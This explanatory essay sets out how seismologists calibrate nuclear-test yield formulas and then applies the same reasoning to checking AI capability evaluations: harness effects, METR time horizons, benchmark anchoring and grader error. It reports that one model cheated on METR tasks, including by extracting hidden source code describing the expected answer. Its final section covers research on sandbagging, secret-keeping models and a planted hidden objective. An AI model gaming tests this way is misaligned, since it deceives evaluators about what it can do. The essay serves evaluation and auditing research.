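Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log W

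The Nevada formula comes from a 1981 paper by the seismologist John Murphy and applies to well-contained explosions below the water table. Frode Ringdal and colleagues published the Semipalatinsk formula in 1992.

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk should have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get

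log W = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67

which is about 470 kilotons, three times the true yield. The opposite mistake would make a 150-kiloton test in Nevada look like one of 44 kilotons.

The figure depends on the version of the Nevada formula. *Development of a Comprehensive Seismic Yield Estimation System for Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Murphy, Stevens and colleagues, 1993) prints the constant as 3.94, although it cites the same 1981 paper. That version gives about 440 kilotons.

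Analysts can allow for the difference between the sites by subtracting a fixed bias from the Soviet magnitude before they use the Nevada formula. The yield estimate is very sensitive to the bias they choose.

| Bias subtracted | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 467 kt |
| 0.2 | 264 kt |
| 0.3 | 199 kt |
| 0.4 | 150 kt |
| 0.5 | 113 kt |

An analyst who knew about the bias but set it at 0.2 would still have concluded that the test was far above 150 kilotons. The two lines also have different slopes, so no single bias is right for every yield. The lines are 0.53 units apart at one kiloton and 0.40 at 150 kilotons.

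### How the upper mantle weakens the waves

Evernden and Marsh (1987) attribute the bias to differences in the crust and upper mantle. Nevada is in a tectonically active region, where the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The upper mantle beneath Semipalatinsk is older and colder, so more of the energy reaches distant stations.

Seismologists describe the loss with a quantity called t\*, which is the wave's travel time divided by a measure of how well the rock preserves its energy. A wave of frequency f shrinks by the factor

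e^(−π f t\*)

If t\* is 0.3 seconds larger for waves from Nevada than for waves from Semipalatinsk, the Nevada waves arrive 2.6 times weaker at 1 hertz, a typical frequency for P waves. This lowers the magnitude by 0.41, almost exactly the gap between the two formulas at 150 kilotons.

For a surface wave with a period of 20 seconds, the same difference in t\* would reduce the amplitude by only about 5%. Surface waves therefore seem to avoid most of the bias, but they have another source of error, because an explosion can also release stress stored in the surrounding rock, which sends out its own surface waves. When Murphy's team added a surface-wave estimate to their other measurements of one Soviet test, the uncertainty in the combined yield grew from a factor of 1.55 to a factor of 1.96.

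### The argument over Soviet compliance

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the US Senate had still not approved the treaty, but both governments considered themselves bound by it.

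The Reagan administration's charge that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit depended on the bias. The United States had published enough of its own yields to calibrate the Nevada site, as Evernden and Marsh noted, but it had no comparable Soviet figures. In January 1987, the seismologist Lynn Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Soviet yields had generally been overestimated and that the Soviet Union was complying with the limit.

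Administration officials also objected that seismic estimates were too uncertain to enforce the 150-kiloton limit. The physicist Frederick Lamb put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without site calibration and 1.3 with it. Suppose these are 95% limits, the estimates are unbiased, and a government accepts a 2.5% risk of making a false accusation. With a factor of 1.5, it could accuse the other side only if a test's estimated yield exceeded 225 kilotons, which would happen in about 28% of tests with a true yield of 200 kilotons. With a factor of 1.3, the threshold would fall to 195 kilotons and about 57% of those tests would exceed it.

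The officials were therefore right that seismology could miss a moderate violation and that calibration would help. But the same uncertainty weakened their accusations, since the estimated yield of a test that complied with the treaty could easily come out above 150 kilotons. How much uncertainty a government should tolerate was partly a political question. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires judging how much risk is acceptable.

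The administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, technicians lower a cable into a hole about 50 feet from the nuclear device. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which this happens gives the yield. The upper mantle has little effect on the measurement because it is taken beside the explosion, but the method requires access to the other country's test site before the test. Lamb considered it more intrusive than seismic monitoring.

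Official Russian publications of 1996 and 1997 list only two underground tests at Semipalatinsk above 150 kilotons, one in 1972 and one in 1973, both before the limit took effect. These publications support Sykes's view, although they come from the side accused of exceeding the limit. Khalturin and colleagues found that seismic estimates agree well with the total yield announced for each year from 1964 to 1989. Comparing yearly totals would reveal a large general bias in the estimates but could miss a single test slightly over the limit.

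### The Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, each country let the other measure the yield of a nuclear explosion at its test site. The first explosion was in Nevada, and the second, on 14 September, was at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site. The on-site measurements were meant to provide an explosion at each site whose yield the other side had measured for itself, which the argument had lacked.

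Murphy's team used the Soviet explosion to demonstrate their yield estimation program. They measured its P-wave magnitude as 6.01 and compared several other kinds of signal.

| Basis of the estimate for the Soviet explosion | Yield |
|---|---|
| P-wave magnitude | 121 kt |
| Lg, a slower wave that travels through the crust | 106 kt |
| Frequency content of the P waves | 124 kt |
| Long-period surface waves | 137 kt |
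| First three combined | 117 kt (75–181) |
| P-wave magnitude, with the Nevada formula | 362 kt |

The team's statistical test found the explosion consistent with the 150-kiloton limit when they used the Semipalatinsk formula, but they would have reported a violation from the same recordings if they had used the Nevada formula. The data cannot strictly prove compliance, because the combined estimate's range extends above 150 kilotons.

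The agreement between the first four estimates is encouraging but does not replace a comparison with the on-site yield, because Soviet explosions had also shaped the formulas used to make them. Murphy and colleagues' published summary lists the CORRTEX yield as "not available". They compared their method with three earlier tests for which Soviet scientists had published yields. Their estimates were 128, 139 and 205 kilotons, and the published values were 125, 140 and 165. Adjusting the formulas removed the average excess of about 8%, but individual results still scattered.

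One calibrated explosion may not represent even its own test site. Murphy's team noted that the 1988 charge was in granite, while most earlier explosions at Shagan River were in other rock. They also found that the P-wave magnitude was usually slightly higher than the Lg magnitude near the 1988 explosion, but as much as 0.15 lower in the north-east of the site. If weak P waves caused that whole difference, an analyst who ignored it would underestimate yields there by more than a third. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) combined P-wave magnitudes with two other measures of size to estimate the yields of 96 Shagan River explosions.

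The treaty entered into force in 1990 with a revised protocol.

### Places where no one knows a yield

For a magnitude 5.0 explosion at a new site, the Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of 5.4 kilotons and the Nevada formula gives 21. Analysts have to decide from the geology which of the two the new site resembles more, or look for a known explosion nearby.

The Soviet Union's civil explosions provide some such checks. *Borovoye Digital Seismogram Archive for Underground Nuclear Tests During 1966–1996* (Kim, Richards and colleagues, 2001) lists one in the Tyumen region in October 1978, with a yield of 22 kilotons and a magnitude of 5.5. It was in sandstone and shale, about 1,700 kilometres from Semipalatinsk. From that magnitude, the Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of 25 kilotons and the Nevada formula gives 89, so the Semipalatinsk calibration carried over well. This is probably because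 both places are in the stable interior of the continent, but one explosion is not enough to establish how widely the formula holds.

No foreign team has measured the yield of a North Korean test on site. *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships* (Patton and Randall, 2014) found that a surface-wave formula from Nevada gives yields for these tests about twice as large as estimates from P waves. Depth may explain part of the difference. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) inferred from explosions at Semipalatinsk that shallow explosions push harder up and down than sideways, which changes the strength of their surface waves. If so, two explosions with the same yield and P-wave magnitude can produce different surface waves because one was buried deeper.

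*Transportable Absolute Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Delbridge, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to work at any site. Its yield estimates for the six North Korean tests agree with earlier ones, which makes a gross error less likely. The evidence would be stronger if the method had also predicted a yield that someone then measured directly.

The problem becomes worse when analysts apply a formula to a different place, kind of explosion and magnitude scale all at once. *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data* estimates yields with two formulas, one derived from chemical explosions on land and the other from nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, in the Russian Arctic. The nuclear formula was made for P-wave magnitudes in the kiloton range, but the study applies it to local magnitudes of much smaller explosions. For a magnitude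 of 2, the chemical formula gives 7.5 tonnes and the nuclear formula gives 1 tonne. The study presents these yields only as a guide to relative size.

### Chemical explosions in place of nuclear ones

Seismologists who calibrate with chemical explosions need to know whether nuclear ones produce similar waves. The clearest comparison is the Non-Proliferation Experiment of 22 September 1993, when US researchers set off about 1,300 tonnes of chemical explosive underground at the Nevada site. They fired it as a single, well-contained charge, as in a nuclear test. The explosion's magnitude was 4.1, close to the 4.0 predicted by the Nevada formula for nuclear explosions.

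Well-contained chemical explosions at Degelen Mountain, in the Semipalatinsk test site, also nearly fit the formula for nuclear explosions at that site. One was a 600-tonne charge that Soviet scientists fired in June 1961, four months before their first underground nuclear test, partly to learn how strong the signals would be. Two others were the Omega shots of 1998 and 1999.

| Chemical explosion | Charge | Magnitude | Semipalatinsk formula | Nevada formula |
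|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 1993 | 1,300 t | 4.1 | 340 t | 1,700 t |
| Degelen, 1961 | 600 t | 4.4 | 910 t | 4,100 t |
| Omega-1, Degelen, 1998 | 100 t | 3.8 | 140 t | 710 t |
| Omega-2, Degelen, 1999 | 100 t | 3.7 | 100 t | 540 t |

The right site's formula gives yields between 1.0 and 1.5 times the charge, while the other site's formula is wrong by a factor of four to seven. For these four explosions, the region mattered far more than the difference between chemical and nuclear energy. The comparison is approximate, because a tonne of the explosive may not release the same energy as a tonne of TNT, and the magnitude of the 1961 shot was converted from another scale.

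An explosion in Kyrgyzstan had raised the same issue during test-ban talks decades earlier. Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in March 1960, had produced signals as strong as those a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would produce in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this without confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet claim understandable given the bias discovered later. The two formulas alone equate 660 tons at Semipalatinsk with about 3 kilotons in Nevada, which accounts for much of the difference.

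A calibration shot is usually much smaller than the tests it is meant to represent, which adds another uncertainty. Suppose seismologists fire a 100-tonne shot at a new site and use the result to set the constant in the formula, without knowing whether the slope is 0.75 or 0.81. The choice of slope changes the estimated yield by about 20% for a one-kiloton test and by a factor of about 1.75 for a 150-kiloton test.

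Four contained explosions also cover few kinds of rock. US laboratories have since fired smaller chemical charges in Nevada for the Source Physics Experiment, first in granite and later in dry, loose sediment, and they began another series in October 2023. Using chemical explosives in different rocks lets researchers measure the rock's effect without also changing the type of explosion.

### Why a mine blast is a poor substitute

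Most chemical explosions differ from a single contained charge. Mining companies usually fire many small charges in rows, with short delays between them, to break the rock without shaking the surroundings more than necessary. The waves from the separate charges partly cancel, so the blast produces a much weaker signal than a single charge of the same total size would.

To measure this, Khalturin and colleagues drew a line through the strongest signals they found from explosions in hard rock:

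M(max) = 4.64 + 0.73 log W

They call the amount by which an explosion falls below this line its magnitude deficit, and they divide it into three parts:

deficit = effect of the firing method + effect of the rock at the source + effect of the region

Mining and construction blasts typically have a magnitude deficit of 1.5 to 2. With a deficit of 1.75, a 300-tonne quarry blast, large enough to fall under the treaty's voluntary notification rule, produces the same magnitude as a contained charge of about 1.2 tonnes. The most extreme case was an explosion of more than 11,000 tonnes that levelled a hilltop for an airport at Zhuhai, China. Its magnitude was 3.1, about the same as that of a 9-tonne single charge in Kazakhstan.

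Ignoring this difference would have made the test ban look almost impossible to monitor. The world's industries were using about 5 million tonnes of explosive a year. If all their blasts had produced waves as efficiently as nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, seismologists would have faced hundreds of blasts a year above magnitude 4.5 and thousands between 3.5 and 4.5. Earthquake bulletins showed about a hundredth as many.

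Applying a hard-rock calibration to underwater explosions causes the opposite error. Small charges fired 70 metres down in the Dead Sea had magnitudes about 0.8 units above the hard-rock line, so an analyst who used that line would overestimate the charge by a factor of about twelve. The larger Dead Sea shots of 1999 therefore could not set a yield formula for explosions in the surrounding rock, though they could calibrate travel times well. Similarly, a calibration based on sound may not hold in winter if it was made in summer.

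### Identification and travel times

Seismologists can mistake chemical explosions for nuclear tests. Khalturin and colleagues studied 57 events on or near the Semipalatinsk site before Russia had published the dates of its tests. The published dates later showed that they had identified all the nuclear tests and earthquakes correctly, but had mistaken two of the 27 chemical explosions for nuclear tests and left two others undecided. Earlier publications had reported more than half of the 29 chemical explosions in their 2001 study as nuclear tests. Other researchers had treated one of these, from September 1988, as a nuclear test in a study of how consistent Lg magnitudes were.

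Because a contained chemical explosion produces seismic signals similar to those of a nuclear one, it is useful for checking whether a network can tell explosions from earthquakes, but it can't show whether the network can tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Results from one site also may not hold at another, because burial depth and stress released from nearby rock affect the surface waves that analysts compare with P waves.

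Travel times depend much less on the kind of source. Once a wave has left the area around its source, its speed depends on the rock, not on whether a nuclear device, a chemical charge or an earthquake produced it. Kazakh seismologists could therefore use the Omega shots and archived nuclear tests in the same travel-time tables, although the nuclear tests were often far larger. Some error remains because analysts may read the arrival of a weak signal too late and because earthquake depths are uncertain.

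Travel-time corrections depend on the path, as the differences of several seconds at Borovoye showed. But seismologists who know a region's travel times can locate a new kind of source accurately. Khalturin and colleagues used travel times measured along a line between the Pamir mountains and Lake Baikal, adjusted slightly for north-eastern Kazakhstan, to locate 17 small nuclear tests at Degelen from stations 500 to 1,400 kilometres away. When the true positions of the tunnel entrances became available in 1998, they showed that the average error was about 5 kilometres and that the locations as a group were shifted by less than 1 kilometre.

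## Running known AI models through an evaluation to check the evaluation

The seismologists who located small nuclear tests at Degelen could check their results in 1998, when the true positions of the tunnel entrances became available. Evaluators have no comparable record of what an AI model can do. They can only estimate it from tests, so they can't check a test result against an independent measurement. But they can run a familiar model through the test again and see whether the result changes.

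### The parts of an automated evaluation

Most automated evaluations test language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to whatever text they receive. Intercode, a set of 79 computer-security puzzles, is a typical example. In each puzzle, the model has to find a flag, which is a string of characters hidden on a computer, such as in an encrypted file.

A program called the harness sends the model the task. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it and sends back the output. This continues until the model submits an answer, gives up or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An automatic grader then compares the answer with an answer key. If a task has no single right answer, the grader is often another language model. The score is usually the share of tasks the model passes.

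| Part | What can go wrong | What rerunning the same model can show |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Missing files, unclear instructions | Whether old and new tasks give similar scores |
| Harness | Too little memory, missing tools | Whether a different harness changes the score |
| Grader | Fails right answers or passes wrong ones | Little, because regrading saved answers is a cleaner test |
| Calculation of the score | Mistakes in the statistics | Nothing, because recalculating from saved results is enough |

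A rerun shows that the evaluation has changed, but not which result is closer to the truth. Researchers can similarly use the repeated explosions at Hukkakero to detect changes in the atmosphere without knowing the exact yield. To find an error that stays the same from run to run, evaluators need independent information about the model's ability.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The test consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

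The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
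| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two harnesses' scores differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by more than twice that at low effort, so no single correction converts one harness's scores into the other's. Similarly, one average time correction at Borovoye did not work for waves from every direction.

ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Many news reports wrongly mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores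 7.8%.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled the company's researchers because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They suspected the harness, and when they turned on the two features, the score tripled. This is close to using a model of known capability to check an evaluation, but the check was loose. Success in mathematics doesn't show how well a model should do at unfamiliar games, and OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score. ARC Prize's later runs with Astra make the finding more credible because ARC Prize does not sell the model.

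### The same attempts, counted in different ways

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses their ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It is not the length of time a model can work on its own, a misreading that METR (2026) has tried to correct. To calculate it, METR runs each model several times on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve:

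p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

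| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The highest figure is an extrapolation, since no task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours.

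METR probably could not have anticipated this problem by rerunning an older model, because it had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested with the same harness. A model deliberately made to cheat might have been a better check.

The calculation can also be wrong when everyone agrees on which attempts succeeded. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction shortened the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Its program had included a penalty on β², which made the curves too shallow. A shallower curve falls more slowly, so for a strong model it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

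The estimate is sensitive to this because very easy tasks also affect the slope, β. With a time horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, a model should fail a one-minute task about once in 700 attempts. With a β of 0.6, it should fail about once in 50. Occasional failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower. METR tried replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This made the results strictly better, but the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

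Simulated results from an invented model with a known time horizon could have revealed the mistaken penalty, much as the artificial signals in Utah revealed that both infrasound detectors merged short signals. Rerunning a model would not have revealed it, because the same program would have repeated the error.

### Old models on new tasks

In January 2026, METR changed both its tasks and its harness, and reran 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The new task set had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, compared with 14 before. METR (2026) ran three models with every combination of old and new tasks and harnesses to separate the effects of the two changes.

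| Time horizon in minutes | Old tasks, old harness | Old tasks, new harness | New tasks, old harness | New tasks, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the harness explained a relatively small part of the overall change. This fits the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. For GPT-4o, however, changing only the harness lowered the estimate about as much as changing only the tasks.

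The comparison is more informative than the wide confidence intervals around these estimates make it look. The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but the old tasks were the same in both harnesses. METR therefore also compared the scores task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old harness. Comparing two explosions at the same station helps seismologists in the same way, because errors shared by both measurements cancel.

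The result of such a check depends on which models are rerun. If METR had rerun only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have found a change of 7% and might have concluded that the scale had hardly changed. But the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old scale and 59 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Evaluators therefore need reference models at several levels of ability, just as a station needs known events in several directions.

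METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it prefers the new set. The reruns can't show which set gives the more accurate time horizon, because that depends partly on how long the tasks take humans. METR had measured this for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its later analysis suggests that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Most of the long tasks would get a poor grade if tasks were graded for ground truth.

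### A scale tied to two models

Different models often take different tests, so their scores are hard to compare directly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which adapts a statistical technique for comparing students who sat different exams (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls a test a benchmark). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

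expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the difficulty. On ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle test with a slope of 0.21, a model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it has to gain about 35.

A computer estimates all three kinds of number at once from the published scores. Models that took several benchmarks link them together, much as stations that recorded several explosions link their locations. The result still has no natural zero or unit, because adding ten to every C and every D would predict exactly the same scores. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them:

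ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the raw capabilities of the two anchor models. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the anchors, has a score of exactly 130.00 with no uncertainty, while the original GPT-4 has 126.19, with an interval of 120.78 to 130.06. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score has no uncertainty because Epoch AI chose its value. Nobody has measured the model's ability independently, so it isn't equivalent to a surveyed explosion, and any error in the anchors' raw estimates becomes an error in every other model's score.

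Suppose the two anchor models have raw capabilities of 2 and 4, with GPT-5 at 4, and a newer model has a raw capability of 5, which gives it an ECI of 160. If a faulty benchmark lowers the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.8 and leaves the others unchanged, GPT-5's ECI stays at 150 because it is an anchor, and the newer model's rises to 163. The newer model's ability hasn't changed, and the anchors' scores don't reveal the error. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that scores can shift slightly as new data arrive, even for models whose own data are unchanged, and that the anchor values may be revisited.

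The anchors make scores comparable, but they do not check the benchmarks. To check them, Epoch AI would have to compare each model's score on a benchmark with the score the formula predicts. Even that would miss a benchmark that overstated every model's ability equally, because the benchmark would just seem easier than it is.

### Several institutes, the same models

An evaluator who reruns a model may repeat their own mistakes, so it helps if someone else runs it too. Government institutes that test AI models have held three joint exercises since 2024. According to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), they work through a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, the United States and Kenya.

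The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in November 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. The network used an open model from the Llama family. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so several institutes can test exactly the same model. The network's main lesson was that small differences in method can change the results a great deal.

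The second exercise, in February 2025, covered safety in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) says the exercise aimed to develop a common method and to compare a language model's grading with that of humans. The institutes had more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran both models on its own platform for all ten languages, and the other institutes worked on the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises this arrangement and finds no record that Kenya had a right to repeat the evaluation. The arrangement also weakens the exercise as a check, since a fault in Singapore's setup would have affected every language. In the treaty's proficiency tests, by contrast, each laboratory analyses the samples with its own equipment.

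The third exercise came closer to such a comparison. The British, Australian and European Union bodies each ran two open models, called E and F, on Intercode and on Cybench, a harder set of 40 security tasks. To make sure their setups were consistent, they first agreed on baseline settings of ten attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens. Each body then varied different settings. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of benchmark affected the results most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, partly because the models found other ways to run the same commands.

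Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at high temperatures (temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is), while Model F was hardly affected. They suggest that Model F was less sensitive because its other settings already excluded unlikely words. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives the opposite result, with Model F declining. Seah and colleagues' full report is more likely to be right, because its detailed figures show Model E's average score on Intercode falling by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. An evaluator who used the summary to choose settings for these models would have adjusted the wrong one, just as an error in a copied firing time for the second Dead Sea shot would have misled a seismologist by six seconds.

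### Checking the grader

Another part of the third exercise tested whether models would leak private information or help with fraud. Two other language models graded the results, and human annotators reviewed them. In about 23% and 28% of cases, the graders disagreed with the humans about whether the model had passed. For most languages, the graders were more lenient than the humans.

How often a grader disagrees with humans doesn't by itself show how wrong the final score is. If humans pass 40% of attempts and the grader disagrees on 23%, the grader could pass anywhere from 17% to 63%, depending on the direction of its mistakes. If the mistakes are equally common in both directions, it would pass 40% and seem perfectly accurate.

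The annotators could see the graders' verdicts, so the human verdicts are not an independent answer key either. Some annotators may have accepted doubtful verdicts they would not have reached themselves, so the true disagreement could be larger. The IDC has a similar problem when its analysts start from an automatic event list. Evaluators could avoid it by having people label saved transcripts without seeing automatic grades, then running every new version of the grader on the same transcripts. Saved transcripts are also a more stable reference than a model, which may produce a different transcript each time.

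### Wrong answers and broken tasks

If the answer key is wrong for 10% of tasks, the grader marks correct answers to those tasks as failures every time. A perfect model scores 90%, and a model that should score 80% gets about 72%. Rerunning either model gives the same misleading score.

A strong model can still help find such mistakes if people look at the tasks it unexpectedly fails. METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53 when it revised its set in January, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. In the third joint exercise, the institutes examined transcripts of the Intercode puzzles and found two clear examples of mistakes. They chose to look at one puzzle because both models had failed it in all ten attempts. It required a file from the internet that people could open in a web browser but the test computer could not reach.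 In the other puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

These two puzzles could change the score by at most about two points, but they were part of a wider problem. A language model that scanned the transcripts flagged failures to reach the internet in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard puzzles and in very few of the easy ones. The institutes had defined a hard puzzle as one with a pass rate below 50%, so a puzzle that the test computer made impossible would count as hard.

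A search for typical error messages found such problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In a related set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts and Model F 56.5%. If every failure with an error message had been a success, the figures would have been about 72% and 74%, putting Model F ahead. That assumption is extreme, because the institutes believe that more capable models could have solved these puzzles another way. But the calculation shows that faults in an evaluation can affect one model more than another, so even the ranking may be unreliable.

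### Keeping a reference model the same

Even an unchanged model gives varying results. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, its scores on two runs with one attempt per puzzle could differ by up to about 15 percentage points by chance, at 95% confidence. With ten attempts per puzzle, the limit falls to about 5 points. A change in the evaluation that shifts scores by less than that could go unnoticed without many more attempts.

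Companies also withdraw models, which is one reason METR produced new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models. Two of those estimates combine the new tasks with the old harness because the models were withdrawn before METR could run them on the new one. Some models were still available but too old for the new setup. To run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR would have had to make major changes to how the harness lets a model use tools, and it would then no longer have been testing them in quite the same way.

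Evaluators can keep a copy of an open model, but they also have to keep the software that runs it. Many use a hosting company instead, and the programmer Simon Willison warns that the same open model can perform differently from one host to another. Some hosts store the weights with less precision to save memory. Others get the format for using tools slightly wrong, and the precision alone is not enough to predict a model's performance. Evaluators therefore need to record a reference model's host, software and settings as well as its name, much as the depth and type of explosive must be recorded for a calibration shot.

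Another risk is contamination, where a model has seen the tasks or answers during training, so its score overstates its ability. METR checked for this by leaving out the small part of its task set that is public, which cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The time horizons of most models changed by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic, which developed Claude Opus 4.6, told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects the model's particular strength at a handful of optimisation tasks, but the scores alone don't rule out contamination.

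An old model is safer in this respect, because its training ended before anyone wrote the new tasks. It can still find published answers if the harness gives it internet access. It also becomes less useful as tasks get harder. GPT-4, with a time horizon of under four minutes, would fail almost every eight-hour task, so evaluators could not use it to check whether those tasks work properly. UK AISI recommends trying out token limits beforehand on a model comparable to the one under test.

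Evaluators would therefore have to replace their reference models regularly and run the old and new ones side by side while the old ones are still available. Each replacement adds some error to the scale. If each error is 10% and independent of the others, four replacements produce a combined error of about 20%, or more if they all shift the scale in the same direction.

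## AI models with planted abilities or faults as tests of automated evaluators

Testing old models alongside new ones can keep a scoring scale consistent, but it doesn't measure the full capability of any of them. A score depends on how much of a model's capability the test elicits, which is why two harness settings could triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Unless a model has cheated, guessed well or seen the answers before, its score is a lower limit on its capability, and a better test may raise that limit.

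It is even harder to establish that a model lacks an ability. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) needed some models that were certainly not hiding anything. They knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability during training, so they accepted only models whose scores had fallen by five percentage points or less. Researchers also often don't know the ground truth about harmful behaviour that arises on its own (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026).

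To test automated evaluators, researchers train a known property into a model. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. The property can be a harmless fact, an ability that the model normally conceals, or a fault such as flattering every user. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, released three families of models that keep secrets. One family gives clues about a secret word, and anyone who knows the word can check an auditor's answer.

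In a blind audit, one team prepares the models and asks other people or an automated agent to find the planted property without telling them what it is. This tests the auditors and their tools, much as an unannounced explosion would test the analysts at the IDC.

### Four human teams and many agents

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to earn high scores from the programs that grade a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams looked for the objective and three found it. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. The teams could not repeat the audit because they now knew the answer.

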